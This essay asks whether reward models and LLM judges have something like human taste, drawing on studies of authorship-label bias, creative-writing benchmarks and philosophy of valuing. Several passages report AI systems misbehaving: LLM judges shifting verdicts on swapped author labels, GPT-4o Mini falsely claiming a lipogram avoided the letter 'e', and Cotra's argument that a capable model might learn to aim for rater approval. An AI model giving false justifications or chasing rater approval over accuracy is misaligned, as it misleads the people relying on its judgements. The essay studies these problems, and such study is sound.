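The origin of a preference is also a separate question from what a person values. Even if Kohn and Mithen are right that a taste for symmetry spread because symmetrical handaxes revealed good mates, an early human could still have loved the symmetry for itself. Similarly, evolution may explain why parents love their children without showing that they love them only as a means of passing on their genes.

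Functional beauty makes it harder to tell whether people value a look for itself or as a sign of usefulness, because the look they enjoy is partly a look of working well. Someone who learns that a sturdy-looking chair is weak loses a reason to buy it and may also find it less beautiful. They weren't necessarily treating its look as a sign of strength, because on Parsons and Carlson's account, knowing what a thing is for can be part of how we see its beauty.

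People may also admire a thing for the work that went into it. If a machine could grind a perfect copy of a fine handaxe in seconds, the copy would look the same and cut just as well, but someone who admired the maker's skill would still have a reason to prefer the original.

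## Does a reward model's liking for style resemble human taste?

Language models, like people, judge work partly by who supposedly made it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write another version of each in the same style. Then they asked 556 people and 13 language models which of the two better matched the intended style. Some comparisons named no authors, some named the right ones and some swapped the names.

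| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on the same texts moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The effect on the models was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned a human prejudice in training, but didn't test where the bias came from.

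This bias is stronger in the models than in people. Reward models and people favour lists about equally, and both favour attractive faces, but reward models rate jargon and vague answers more highly than people do.

If a reward model and people favour the same style, that is weak evidence that they share a taste. The model learns from people's choices, so it should match them on any feature that often distinguishes the response they prefer. Comparing the two on responses that lack the usual clues, such as factual errors, is more informative.

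### When neither text is wrong

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a comparison in *Beyond Correctness*. Two writing instructors planned requests for 51 kinds of writing, from poems and martial-arts fiction to product reviews. Twenty language models answered each request five times. An automatic filter then discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request.

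Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original and fit to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
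| Four standard reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Fourteen LLM judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard reward models matched the annotators 52.7% of the time across both languages. The three RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before they choose, and Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. But the headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The three models average about 65% across both languages, and one of them scores barely above chance in Chinese.

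Other results count against reasoning as the explanation. LLM judges that reasoned at length did no better than those that didn't. The other two RM-R1 models also reason before they choose, yet they scored 11 to 25 points below the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Something else about that model probably matters, such as its training data.

Standard reward models can have a taste in writing even if their average agreement with annotators is near 50%, because a model that scores every text always prefers one of the two. With 1,200 pairs, guessing would rarely land more than three points from 50%, yet the reward model RM-Mistral-7B matched the annotators on 62.6% of English pairs. OpenAI's o3, as a judge, matched them on only 42.0% of Chinese pairs, which is too low for guessing and means it tended to prefer the text that the annotators liked less.

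Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, so these two models probably got 2 and 9 answers right out of 11. The English results for two of the standard models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

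The pairs don't isolate taste completely. The researchers excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The typical rejected Chinese text scored 1, a grade that the guidelines also give for awkward wording and rigid templates. Some pairs therefore compare good writing with clumsy writing. This makes the standard models' results look worse, because the models failed to match the annotators even where part of the difference was ordinary competence.

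A judge that agrees with people about finished stories does not necessarily train a better writer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned first predicted people's preferences between fixed pairs of stories better than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained better story-writing models, according to a larger model that compared the results. That larger model also answered without reasoning and came from the same family as the judges, so it may have favoured writers trained by judges like itself.

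### Judges' taste in fiction

All the texts in that comparison came from language models, but LLM judges and people differ in another way when some of the texts are by humans. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stories were scored from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities by 115 people, mostly native Italian speakers reading in Italian or English, and by Llama 3.3 70B as an LLM judge. Neither was told who had written each story.

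| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no clear difference between the two groups on any of these four qualities. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

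The judge also seems to have rated creativity by different qualities than people did. Its creativity scores tracked elaboration, the amount of detail in a story, most closely, while people's tracked novelty, originality and surprise. On the human-written stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). Each story had only about two human ratings, so noise would have weakened any correlation, but the correlation for elaboration was higher (0.31) with the same raters.

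Tutone and colleagues call the judge's bias self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories, so "shared taste" is a better term. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five language models chose between human-written and model-written product descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The analysis found no reliable sign that models favoured their own writing beyond this common preference. Its author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest.

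People, like reward models, sometimes prefer machine prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers with training in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases when the models had only prompts to work from. After the researchers trained the models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI versions in both conditions. *Technologies of Literature* discusses a study of poetry in which non-expert readers also generally preferred AI imitations of canonical poets.

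People can also prefer predictable prose. Tutone and colleagues' human raters scored stories as slightly more effective when a language model could predict the text more easily. When Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs, often because the other had stopped making sense.

Some models rate nonsense highly, at least in short passages. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man, rain and a surveillance camera, and made them steadily more absurd. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks for literary quality to phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with reasoning switched on. Henry Shevlin,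 a philosopher at Cambridge, doubted that people are very different, but testing this would require human ratings of the same phrases.

### Once the answer is known to be wrong

People who value polish only as a sign of correctness should stop favouring a polished answer when they learn it is wrong. An experimenter can put an LLM judge in a similar position by showing it a correct answer first.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem alone and then showed it that solution, the failures fell to 3.

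GPT-4 could evidently solve most of these problems, but the answers it was judging misled it. So most of its mistakes came from failing to notice errors, as many of the crowd workers' mistakes probably did. But the experiment measured judgments of correctness and didn't vary how polished the answers were, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would still have liked a well-presented answer after noticing it was wrong.

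A standard reward model is harder to inform. A developer can paste the right answer into the request, but ordinary training doesn't teach the model to use it. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Personalized RewardBench*. Reward models became less accurate at predicting what a user would want when they were given the raw history of that user's past questions.

The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured confident wording about as strongly on questions they ranked wrongly as on those they ranked correctly. This persistent preference is hard to interpret. If a person still likes a style after learning that it is no longer a useful sign of quality, that suggests they value the style for itself. A reward model may still favour the style only because its training never included that information.

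One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so judges could check for errors themselves. The English translation of Queneau's version never uses the letter, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times. With correct labels, the language models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials. When it was labeled as human-written, they chose it in 23 of 36. People chose it less often when it was mislabeled, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 with correct labels.

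The human numbers are small enough that the drop could be chance. Still, the false label led the models, but not people, to judge the broken rule less harshly. The label was a claim about the author, so the models weren't responding only to how the text looked here.

### The same flourish a thousand times

The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people often come to like unfamiliar words and shapes more after repeated exposure. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled many later experiments and found that liking typically rises at first and then falls as exposure continues.

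A painting's quality may affect whether people like it more or less after seeing it repeatedly. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise. The more often the students saw a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais didn't fall in the same way. Perhaps repeated viewing gave the students time to notice the flaws in Kinkade's work.

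Repetition doesn't lower a reward model's scores in this way, because its parameters stay fixed after training and it keeps no memory of earlier answers. The same answer to the same request gets the same score every time. If the model gives one opening line 1.0 and another 0.9, a system that picks the higher score will always use the first. A reader who started with the same scores, but whose liking for a line dropped by 0.2 each time it appeared, would prefer the second line in the next answer.

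The difference comes partly from how developers collect preferences. Raters usually see one pair of answers at a time and judge each pair on its own, so their labels contain little information about whether they would tire of a format, such as bulleted lists, after seeing it many times. Even a reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would miss this effect. This may help explain why a habit such as the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models can keep earning reward after users tire of it.

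Reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the judge still sees each story alone or in a pair. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the trained writers' styles converged whether or not the judges reasoned first. Developers could show a judge many outputs together and ask it to mark down repetition. Each score would then depend on what else the judge had just read, which is closer to how a reader's liking works, but the developers would be choosing how quickly repetition lowers the scores.

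### Reasons and second thoughts

For Hume, a good critic corrects first impressions through practice and comparison. A standard reward model produces a number without reasons, so it has no first impression to revisit. LLM judges do give reasons, and Haverals and Martin examined how swapping the authors' names affected them.

In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions as well as Queneau's. The researchers matched 5,846 pairs of explanations, each from one model comparing the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts obeyed the rules of the exercise, the model favoured a different text on that criterion after the swap 30.1% of the time. For clarity, the figure was 9.0%.

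On the science-fiction exercise, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien words when they were correctly attributed to him, but found them excessive when they were attributed to GPT-4. The models explained each choice after making it, so the explanations may be justifications rather than the real causes. Either way, asking for reasons didn't make the judgements steadier.

People also invent reasons for their tastes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Unreliable explanations are therefore a poor way to tell models from people.

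How someone reacts to discovering a mistake may be a better point of comparison. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews, expert writers who learned that experts had preferred the AI versions lost confidence in their own taste and began to question what good writing is. The conflict between what they liked and what they thought they should like bothered them.

A reward model changes when somebody retrains or edits it. Heilig may have seen something similar in GPT. After the first round of experiments appeared online, GPT began to describe some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted it to recognise them. If so, the correction came from staff who had read about the problem. The later models still favoured new nonsense.

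The research on style gives no reason to suppose that a reward model experiences anything. A high score isn't evidence of pleasure, because a spreadsheet can hold the same number. But experience is hard to rule out, because scientists have no agreed test for it in a machine.

### Does a reward model value anything?

Whether a reward model values polish, in any sense beyond tending to score it higher, depends on what valuing requires, which philosophers disagree about.

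On one view, a stable preference for style is enough if the model keeps choosing style even when that means giving up something else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) take a related approach to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were coherent enough to count, in their view, as values.

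A good example for this view is HPSv3, the image reward model that scored a clean picture far above the dim, noisy one that the caption asked for. We can predict its scores well by assuming that it values clean pictures, even where that preference overrides the request. If a picture editor behaved like this for years, we would say that the editor valued clean pictures without first asking about the editor's feelings.

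But evidence that is persuasive in other cases is weaker here. Consistent choices are informative when a system could have contradicted itself. A standard reward model gives each answer a number, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C. A word counter is just as consistent. An editor who insists on clean pictures may also lose a client, while HPSv3 loses nothing when its preference gives the user the wrong picture. Dennett was willing to ascribe very simple beliefs and desires even to a thermostat. A defender can therefore accept all this and consistently say that reward models value things only slightly more than thermostats do, though this concedes most of the critics' argument.

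A second answer is that a reward model only predicts other people's approval. The philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use "good" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what others call good. A dealer who calls a painting good may mean that collectors will like it, even if he dislikes it himself. A Bradley–Terry score is explicitly an estimate of others' approval, since it is trained to predict which answer a rater picked.

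When a reward model scores jargon higher than people do, engineers call it miscalibrated and try to fix it. But a critic who enjoys a novel that everyone else hates may be eccentric without being wrong just for disagreeing.

Ma and colleagues' results also fit this view. They built 2,830 pairs of generally good answers in which one met a particular user's wishes and the other avoided them. Without information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time. The researchers think it beat guessing because one person's wishes partly overlap with everyone's. The rejected answers also scored somewhat lower on general helpfulness, which would have helped the model. The models seem to have predicted what people in general would like, which sometimes suited the individual.

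The weak point of this argument is that it infers what training produced from what training was for. Children also learn much of their taste from the approval of others, and some end up loving opera. A reward model that keeps rewarding length where people prefer brevity is no longer tracking approval closely. One could call it a bad predictor, or equally say that training to predict approval has produced a preference for length.

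Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point about the policy in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that a policy trained on rewards doesn't necessarily seek reward. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output, so the policy may acquire habits that earned reward in the past without representing reward at all.

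The goblins look like a habit of this kind. They spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI's reward for that style didn't apply, so a policy seeking the reward would have had no obvious reason to mention them. Turner's argument doesn't rule out policies that do seek reward. Ajeya Cotra, also in 2022, argued that a sufficiently capable model trained on human approval might learn to work out what its raters will reward and aim for that. If the raters' tastes changed and the model knew it, a policy that sought approval would adapt at once, while a habit would continue until further training altered it.

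If Turner is right, a chatbot could favor bold type more strongly than the reward model used to train it, or not pursue reward at all. The reward model's scores therefore can't show what the chatbot favors or pursues.

A third group of philosophers would say that scores and habits both leave out what is essential to valuing something. Samuel Scheffler argues in "Valuing" that valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and seeing it as giving one reasons to act. Kant thought pleasure was essential to judging something beautiful. Richard Wollheim added in *Art and Its Objects* that a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on one's own experience of the object, so someone who has only heard that a painting is beautiful can't properly judge it to be so.

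The argument against a resemblance is strongest when a judge's verdicts are copied from other people. Imagine a person who can't taste wine but has memorised which chemical readings go with high marks from Hume's critics. This person could rank the wines in a cellar perfectly, and might even detect the traces of iron and leather left by the key in Hume's story, but it would be odd to say that they loved the wine. A reward model that agreed with the best critics on every poem could be in the same position, so closer agreement with people wouldn't settle whether its liking resembles human taste.

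A believer in the first view can reply that we never observe other people's pleasure directly either, but infer it from what they choose, say and return to. That is a fair reply about pleasure, but it helps less with reasons, which experimenters can test. If someone says they chose a lipogram because it contains no "e", counting the e's can show that the reason is false. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, GPT-4o Mini justified choosing GPT-4's version by saying that it avoided the letter throughout, but the text contained nine e's.
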